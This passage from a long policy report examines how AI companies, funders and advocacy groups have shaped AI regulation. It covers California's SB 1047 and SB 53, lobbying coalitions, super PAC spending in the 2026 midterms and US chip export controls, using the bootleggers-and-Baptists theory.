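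The Assembly committee then made the bill stricter in several ways. It removed an exemption that would have let developers certify their own models as harmless. It closed a loophole that would have let a developer escape most duties by copying a model onto different hardware. It also made audits compulsory from 2028, when a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was close to the licence that Altman had requested a year earlier, except that private auditors would issue it. The committee loosened the requirement that developers be able to shut models down, which open-source developers had complained about, so that it no longer covered copies outside a developer's control.

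On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the next committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the legislature adopted all its amendments. It wanted each developer to publish a safety plan and choose the plan's contents. Under its amendments, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

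Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience building frontier models might therefore require the wrong things.

The committee amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the results.

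| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator | Accepted, but another agency took over some of its powers, including binding requirements for auditors |
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Largely accepted, but the attorney general could still seek court orders in advance |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count in deciding liability | Accepted |
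| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Refused |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Refused |

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version. It did not quite endorse the bill, but it now believed, without being certain, that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The changes that mattered most to it were the removal of the new regulator from the bill and the narrower enforcement before harm occurs.

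Most of the amendments reduced the duties of every covered developer, including Anthropic's competitors, so they are better evidence that Anthropic wanted a weaker rule than that it wanted to raise its rivals' costs. The amendments can still look like capture. Russell Wald of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024) that they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

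The liability clause could have affected companies more unevenly. Under Anthropic's July proposal, a developer whose deficient safety plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. That would have been riskier for Meta, which cannot police its open-weight models after release, than for companies that sell access to closed models. The safety plans, like those in SB 53, would also have burdened Anthropic, Google and OpenAI least, because they already had them. Anthropic openly wanted the law to spread its own approach across the industry, which is consistent with both concern about safety and commercial advantage.

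In its letter, dated the same day as Anthropic's, OpenAI took a different position. It supported the bill's goal but argued that national security and competition with China require federal rules, and it warned that engineers and entrepreneurs could leave California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for risks such as biological weapons. His point is stronger given the alternatives OpenAI offered. The three federal bills it said it had endorsed would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education, but none would have required OpenAI to test a model or publish a safety plan.

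Salib, writing about scholars who believe in AI safety laws but oppose the actual bills, found that many of their objections, such as vague terms and limited enforcement budgets, would apply to any law. He thinks it makes sense to reject a state bill in favour of federal action only if one can describe a better law and has reason to expect Congress to pass it. OpenAI's letter neither describes a better law nor gives a reason to expect one from Congress. Anthropic also preferred federal rules in principle, but told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time.

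Trade associations made harsher arguments than the companies did. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces a letter in which eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, call the harms the bill addresses "entirely theoretical". Transformer found that all the major AI companies, including Anthropic, were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to associations that were. A company does not necessarily agree with every letter its association signs, but it can warn of catastrophic risk in its own name while its fees help pay for a campaign that dismisses the risk.

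The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

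Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing in his veto message that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress failed to act. He also did not object that the bill protected incumbents, and his reasoning implied regulating smaller developers, which the bill left alone. The veto gave the opponents what they wanted, but it is unclear from the message how far their lobbying persuaded him. Eight Californian members of Congress had also urged him to reject the bill.

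Anthropic got more of what it had asked for the following year. SB 53's rules on safety plans, false statements and incident reports match its requests of July 2024, and the law creates no new regulator. However, it omits the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The company's letter may not have caused these similarities, because Senator Scott Wiener's office says SB 53 followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. Still, Anthropic was the only leading developer to back the law, which resembled its earlier proposals more than any other leading developer's.

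### Research on what companies want and how they seek it

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examined a much larger sample than these six companies. It analysed 505 submissions from organisations to a European Commission consultation in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Businesses and business associations made 201 of the submissions. Respondents rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how concerned they were about various dangers of AI and how important they considered six mandatory requirements, including human oversight and clear liability rules.

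Businesses gave the mandatory requirements an average of 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. On concern about AI, businesses averaged 3.92 and non-governmental organisations 4.60. Businesses supported binding rules, but somewhat less than the other groups did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Technology companies averaged 4.06 on the requirements and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

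The results give no sign that technology companies rated the requirements higher than other businesses did, even where the industry was strongest. One would expect higher ratings there if AI incumbents saw strict rules as protection. However, only 52 of the businesses worked in technology, and the study did not separate dominant companies from start-ups. It is also much easier to call human oversight "important" in a questionnaire than to accept a particular clause. When the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for looser rules.

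*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies exert influence. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the topics that policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, seven the companies' status among officials, and seven their influence on the media. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favoured some goals over others. They mainly feared too little regulation, rather than rules designed to drive out small companies. The interviews show what informed observers believe, but they don't measure how often each method works.

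One theory of information management is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using written comments to US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of 13,698 submissions. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

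In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Roughly half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, which was not unusual. Across all types of organisation, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of self-citations. Preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, made up 64% of companies' references to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities.

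Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are not a means of information capture. But they found an apparent division of labour, in which companies rely on websites as sources while the associations that represent them cite laws and government documents. Counting citations cannot establish whose comment changed a rule, and a company with access to a minister may not need to cite sources in a public comment. Agenda-setting, the method that Wei's experts named most often, would have had its effect before an agency invited comments.

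### Safety practices as an argument against regulation

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that AI companies use moral arguments to avoid rules, whereas Yandle's bootlegger uses them to obtain one. When a company evaluates its own models, trains them to behave well and publishes the results, it addresses real concerns, but it can also persuade officials that voluntary standards are enough. In Tran and colleagues' summary of this argument, technical safety claims redirect oversight toward standards that favour AI companies.

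In its *Floor Alert* (2024) opposing SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce said it supported safe AI and cited the voluntary commitments that many of its members had made to the White House, but told legislators that no amendment could fix the bill. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill also cited those commitments. Wiener used the same commitments to argue for his bill, which he presented as a light measure that turned existing promises into law.

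Voluntary safety practices can make a law seem unnecessary, or they can make it seem feasible, as Anthropic argued when it told legislators that its own policy had been a reasonable burden. Yew and Judge identify a function that safety work can serve, but they do not prove that companies do the work for that reason. One can judge a particular company by how it responds when a legislature proposes to make its promises enforceable. OpenAI had promised to manage catastrophic risk but opposed the bill that would have held it to a safety plan. Anthropic accepted enforcement of its promises but resisted letting the state decide what they should contain.

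### Anthropic's delay as a costly act

Actions that cost a company money are harder to dismiss as talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from a vast amount of data. No law required the delay, and competitors did not have to match it.

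Anthropic's sacrifice may be smaller than it sounds. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, and it can use chips that are not pretraining a new model to run experiments or serve customers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate measures the benefit to the public, though, not the cost to Anthropic. A company that pauses alone can lose a lot of money and achieve very little, because its rivals carry on.

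The delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously, since it helps competitors and an ordinary profit-seeking company would avoid it. It is weaker evidence about why they support a law. As with voluntary spending on safety tests, a law that bound everyone would then require little more of Anthropic and would remove its rivals' advantage.

### Which version of the theory fits

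The record best fits the view that AI companies support weak rules. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's law after its penalties were reduced. Four of the five developers signed a European code, and some of them had helped to weaken the duties underlying it. Nearly all of them fought or criticised SB 1047. Google, Meta and Microsoft come closer to supporting rules only in general, at least in the United States, where they pressed for a ban on state laws without a strict federal law to replace them. OpenAI proposed strict rules in 2023 but was opposing strict rules by 2024.

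Anthropic accepted a version of SB 1047 that its competitors rejected, and it opposed the federal ban they wanted. But it also worked to soften SB 1047, and its 2026 draft for Congress asks for less than Amodei's June 2026 essay. Its conduct fits a company that wants moderate rules and prefers to write its own safety plan, but not yet one that uses strict regulation to keep others out.

This test is limited because SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act placed their main duties on companies with very large budgets or revenues. An incumbent had less to gain from these bills than from a law that also burdened small competitors, so its opposition to them does not show how it would respond to a licensing law that did not exempt smaller companies.

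## Tracing money between companies, funders and advocacy groups

When an AI company and an advocacy group support the same bill, they may have reached that position separately, or the company may be paying the group. Payment records help distinguish these cases and classify the coalition as one of Smith and Yandle's four forms: noncooperative (separate campaigns), cooperative (one side funds the other), covert (the company makes the moral argument itself) or coordinated (a politician assembles the coalition).

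### Safety funders with shares in AI companies

Critics of the AI safety movement often point to Anthropic's first investors. In May 2021 the company announced a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, also invested. Both men are major donors to work on AI risk. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

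Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence but no shares, and so no financial reason to want rules that favoured OpenAI.

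Moskovitz's investment did create such a reason. The press reported in 2025 that he had moved his Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit to reduce the conflict of interest. A law that helped Anthropic would then benefit the nonprofit rather than him personally. If the law raised the value of a $500 million holding by 2%, the nonprofit would have another $10 million to give away, perhaps to groups that had campaigned for the law. Tallinn has said that he invests in AI companies partly to displace investors who care less about safety.

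These links would amount to a cooperative coalition if the funders paid advocates to support rules because they expected those rules to raise the value of their own shares. The ownership and the grants are well documented, but that motive is not. Even the 2023 pause letter is ambiguous evidence of motive. A pause would have stopped Anthropic from training a model beyond GPT-4, but Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and could have used the six months to catch up.

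Funders can also pay for staff inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical expertise to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would focus legislators on catastrophic risk and steer them toward licensing rules that suited the leading companies. Horizon says it is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions. Scientific societies have funded similar fellowships in Congress since the 1970s.

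A fellow may have more influence than an outside group with the same funder, because she may help draft a bill. But knowing who paid her salary does not establish what she advised. To classify a fellowship as part of a coalition, an analyst would need to know which bill she worked on, what she recommended, and whether her funder stood to gain from it.

### OpenAI's child-safety coalition in California

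In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, then filed a ballot initiative with similar protections, and OpenAI filed a competing one.

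On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author. The measure would have required companies to use technology to identify children, given parents more control and banned advertising aimed at children.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their partnership publicly, and a state filing that OpenAI (2026) signed on 22 January named the committee campaigning for the measure as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI". However, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* says that the coalition left OpenAI's role out of its public materials and its messages to child-safety groups. The article attributes the $10 million figure to the Wall Street Journal. Several organisations reportedly supported the coalition without knowing who was funding it, and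 one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo. Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* says that at least two groups withdrew.

OpenAI's partnership with Common Sense Media was cooperative. The committee was closer to the covert form, because a company was paying for a campaign in the name of parents and children. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the committee a front group. That goes a little far, because Common Sense Media had campaigned for chatbot rules before OpenAI joined it, and the committee's state filing named the sponsor. But a charity that didn't think to check for a filing could still lend its name without knowing who the sponsor was.

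OpenAI could have gained from the measure without harming any competitor. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. If EPIC's reading is correct, the measure resembled the weak rules that AI companies have supported elsewhere.

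The sponsors put the measure on hold. On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom strongly supporting SB 1119, a bill on chatbots and children's safety that three legislators had led. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* on OpenAI's role in negotiating the law, which is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT.

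### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Months before its own coalition attracted attention, OpenAI demanded to know who was funding its critics. On 19 August 2025 a man brought legal documents from OpenAI to Tyler Johnston's home. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

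At least seven nonprofits received such subpoenas, according to a summary by Particle News. OpenAI asked the groups for information about their donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company wanted to know whether critics who had recently become active were coordinating with Musk, and who paid for their campaigns.

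Musk owns a competing AI company, so payments from him to OpenAI's critics would have created a cooperative coalition. The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode all denied that Musk had funded them. Johnston said he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh only filed a supporting brief. On this evidence, Musk and the nonprofits were at most a noncooperative coalition, objecting to the same company for their own reasons.

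The subpoenas hurt the groups, which denied the accusation. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news reports. Others accused OpenAI of trying to slow or block legal challenges, and some of its employees publicly questioned the subpoenas. Musk lost the case in May 2026 and said he would appeal, UNB reported. The trial was about OpenAI's mission and leadership, so it did not settle who had funded the critics.

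OpenAI's question about large donors was reasonable, but it asked for much more than it needed to answer it. Searching every message that mentions Musk is a serious burden for a group with one employee, and it exposes conversations that have nothing to do with money. OpenAI also held its critics to a stricter standard than it applied to itself. Within five months of the visit to Johnston's home, it was funding a coalition, and some of the coalition's supporters did not know this.

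### Two AI networks in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI industry's election money went through two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums for campaigning if they operate independently of the candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

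| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, their firm, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, and Dario Amodei personally |
| Money raised | $125 million | More than $80 million by 30 June, then $20 million more from Anthropic |
| Election spending by late June, with allied groups | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
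| Largest contest, New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Leading the Future raised more than groups on the safety side, but those groups spent more in the primaries. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) bases the $125 million figure on federal filings. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million. Fortune (2026) reported the late June figures, which are from Transformer.

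Meta kept its money in two committees of its own, which held $65 million and had spent nothing by June, according to an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

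#### Where the money came from

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it has to name its donors, but it is harder to trace where all of its money went. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

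Public First gets most of its money through Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, and other donors gave the remaining $60 million or more. Koltai found that Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. The super PACs' filings name the nonprofit as the source, so voters cannot tell from them who originally gave the money. This leaves a campaign for AI transparency open to criticism, whatever the merits of its policies.

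Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. Many journalists assumed the money would pay for election advertising, and neither organization corrected them. Anthropic had prohibited this use, but it disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer thought the misunderstanding had helped Public First look like a match for its richer opponent. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and stated the restriction in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

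Even with the restriction, Anthropic's money can indirectly support campaigning, because Public First Action can use it for public education and save other donors' money for elections. Tax rules also usually require a nonprofit of this kind to keep political campaigning below half of its spending, so spending $40 million on education would allow it to spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei's personal gift of $1 million went directly to a super PAC that could use it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

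Anthropic and Public First Action are a cooperative coalition, because the company funds the advocates directly and has announced the amounts. Whether Anthropic is a bootlegger depends on the rule. In its July announcement, Anthropic called for independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous models, which could cost it money. It also called for curbs on distillation, which would make it harder for competitors to copy its models. Public First Action has opposed federal preemption of state laws, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of them. If the group opposes the company on that point while accepting its money, that would be good evidence of its independence.

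Leading the Future fits the covert form better. Investors and executives who would profit from lighter rules pay for the campaign and make the public-interest argument for innovation themselves, though they may also believe it. Neither network is clearly a coordinated coalition, since the evidence does not show that a politician brought the donors and advocates together.

#### What the money bought

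The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in the June Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future came to support the final version of the law but still opposed Bores, largely because he had wanted a stricter one. This is consistent with an industry that would accept weak rules but wants to discourage legislators from proposing strong ones. Estimates of the two networks' combined spending on Bores range from $21.3 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) to about $23 million.

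Bores lost, although his supporters at Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not suggest that voters opposed regulation.

Leading the Future became more cautious after that. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sataua's account of the closest races includes these four:

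| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican committee and a group that supports data centres | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $274,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th District | About $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); about $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
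| Montana, 1st District | About $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |

In South Carolina, the money may have hurt Graham, the candidate it was meant to help. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" in a year when voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost, so AI spending was only one of many possible causes. Public First spent more but lost in Florida, as it had in New York.

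A network's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Small gifts to likely winners can still buy goodwill that a legislator may remember when a bill reaches her committee, but election results cannot measure that.

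The advertisements fit Yandle's theory badly. His bootleggers need a moral argument for the rule they want, but Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Both networks were trying to elect sympathetic legislators without persuading voters of anything about AI, so voters could influence AI regulation without knowing it.

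### What funding cannot show

A payment to a group does not show that the money changed the group's view. Funders look for organisations that already agree with them, so a safety group's donors would probably fear AI, and a free-market group's donors would probably dislike regulation, even if no donor had ever changed anyone's mind. The money may only help the group reach more people with the same message. That can still affect whether a law passes, so payments matter to Yandle's theory even when everyone is sincere.

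Comparing a group's position before and after it received the money is more informative. Common Sense Media wanted rules for children's chatbots before it worked with OpenAI, so OpenAI did not give it that view. The partnership could have affected the terms the group would accept, and a clause-by-clause comparison of the vetoed bill, Steyer's first initiative and the joint measure could help show whether it did. But a weaker clause might reflect a sensible compromise with a company that could have spent millions opposing the measure.

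Legislators and journalists could learn a good deal by putting the same questions to every organisation that testifies on an AI bill, including companies, trade associations and think tanks that oppose it:

- Which donors provided more than 5% of your budget in the past two years, and who gave the money to any intermediary that passed it on?
- Do your major donors, directors or senior staff own shares or options in a company that the bill would affect? If they transferred them, when did they do so, and who benefits now?
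- What conditions did the donors attach to the money, and can you publish the agreement?
- Did a company, investor or donor help to write the bill, your amendments or your testimony?
- What was your published position on this subject before the first payment?
- If you lead a coalition, did you tell its members who was paying before they joined?
- Do you pay for anyone who works in a legislator's office or a government agency, and has that person worked on this bill?

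The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary. It would identify donors who could influence a group by threatening to withdraw their money, without naming people who give $50, who may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Organisations could answer all the questions without disclosing private correspondence.

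## Judging the part played by national-security agencies

National-security agencies can influence AI rules without funding anyone's campaign, so donation records are of little use in judging their part. An agency that asks for a rule to protect the public looks like one of Yandle's Baptists. Unlike an ordinary bootlegger, it sells nothing, but it may gain a larger budget, wider legal powers, early access to the best models and a lead over rival states.

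Yandle's assumption that regulators try to minimise harm to themselves, including blame for mistakes, explains more about agencies than calling them bootleggers or Baptists. An official who lets a dangerous chip or model go abroad may have to explain herself to Congress. If she blocks a harmless one, a company and its customers bear the loss, and secrecy may prevent anyone from checking her reasons. She therefore has an incentive to be too strict about exports. A military agency has an incentive to be too lenient about its own use of AI, because limits on that use would reduce its capability.

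Agencies also disagree with one another. The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts exports, the Defense Department buys AI for its own use, and the White House can overrule both.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of AI chips that exceeded certain speeds for computing and for exchanging data with other chips. Officials said China could use such chips for weapons and surveillance. Nvidia, the dominant maker, designed slower versions for Chinese buyers, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover them. In January 2025 the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to much of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how "a simple line drawn around China" became a system that dictated how many chips other countries could import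 and where they could use them.

Most of the large companies disliked the new rule. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) called it "simply incomprehensible and unworkable". Unlike Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic supported stronger controls, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*.

The disagreement became a public quarrel on 30 April 2025, when Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued that export controls were essential for national security and prosperity. The company also said that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*, Nvidia answered that American firms should "focus on innovation" instead of telling "tall tales".

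Nvidia was defending its sales, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because Chinese laboratories compete with it and need chips. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council before he joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025) combined the security argument with a commercial complaint that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to "freeload" on American companies' investment. The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights, the trained parameters of a model, so Anthropic was supporting a limit on itself, though one that would have affected it little because it sells access to its models and keeps the weights.

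The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". It then began charging for exceptions to the remaining controls. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

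### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, which senators added to the annual defence bill in 2025, would have made chip sellers fill American orders before they sold to China and other "countries of concern". Microsoft supported it publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Anthropic also backed it, while Meta and Google took no position.

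The parties to the chip dispute wanted different things and stood to gain in different ways:

| Party | What it wanted | Reason it gave | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates at Americans for Responsible Innovation | American buyers served before Chinese ones | Innovation and national security | Influence over AI policy |
| Biden's security officials | Limits on China, then on much of the world | Military danger and an American lead | Authority over the global chip trade |
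| Trump's White House | Some sales to China | Dependence on American chips would hold back China's own | Revenue, and something to bargain with |
| Anthropic | Strict controls and action against smuggling | Security and an American lead | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell abroad | Controls restrict global competition | Sales in China |
| Microsoft and Amazon | The GAIN AI Act | Supply for American data centres | Earlier delivery and fewer export licences |

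Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Rule's stronger export controls in March but supported those in the GAIN AI Act in November. The Diffusion Rule could have limited where the company built data centres, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have given it priority over Chinese customers for chips. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025), the Act's exemption of "trusted entities" from export licences would also have eased its supporters' operations abroad. Microsoft's choices fit Yandle's expectation that bootleggers attend to the details of regulation.

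The safety advocates made a surprisingly commercial case in a letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) argued mainly that chip shortages were forcing start-ups and universities to wait behind other buyers. It quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors that "Everything's sold out" while his company publicly denied any meaningful scarcity. ARI described chips as important to national security but did not mention catastrophic accidents with AI. The Baptists in this coalition were borrowing an argument from the cloud companies' side, which reverses Yandle's pattern of bootleggers borrowing moral arguments from Baptists.

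The GAIN AI Act would have been a weak way to keep dangerous computing power from China. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, American buyers want 90 and Chinese buyers want 30. If Nvidia shared them in proportion to demand, Americans would get 75 and the Chinese 25. Under the act, Americans would get 90 and the Chinese 10. Nvidia would still sell all 100, although it might lose bargaining power and future business in China. Once Nvidia could make 120, it could fill every order, and only other export controls would keep chips from China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the priority for American buyers would also cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions.

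Congress dropped the act after a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House supported, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The act's supporters included safety advocates, two of the world's largest companies and senior senators from both parties. A mixed coalition may help a rule pass, but this one could not defeat a single company that had the president's support.

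### The chip bills of 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026, when he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and, separately, Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat. After meeting him, Warren announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban some chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). David Sacks and the White House sided with Nvidia, arguing that China would develop its own chips more slowly if it depended on American technology.

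Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were still lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the measures. Their position weakened after lawmakers began questioning Huang about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US prosecutors suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Huang told Congress he had shared no sensitive information.

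On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included three chip measures. The House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The measures would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others of similar power, to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress power over advanced chip exports.
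- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though negotiators softened the original version.

The package would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would stop a Chinese company from renting the chips it cannot buy. For now, the government allows case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

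The smuggling allegations probably explain the bills' recent progress better than commercial support does. Anthropic had wanted tighter controls for well over a year, and the commercially attractive GAIN AI Act had already failed. A ban is also less useful to cloud companies than guaranteed priority in buying chips, although both leave more chips for American buyers.

### The order against Fable 5

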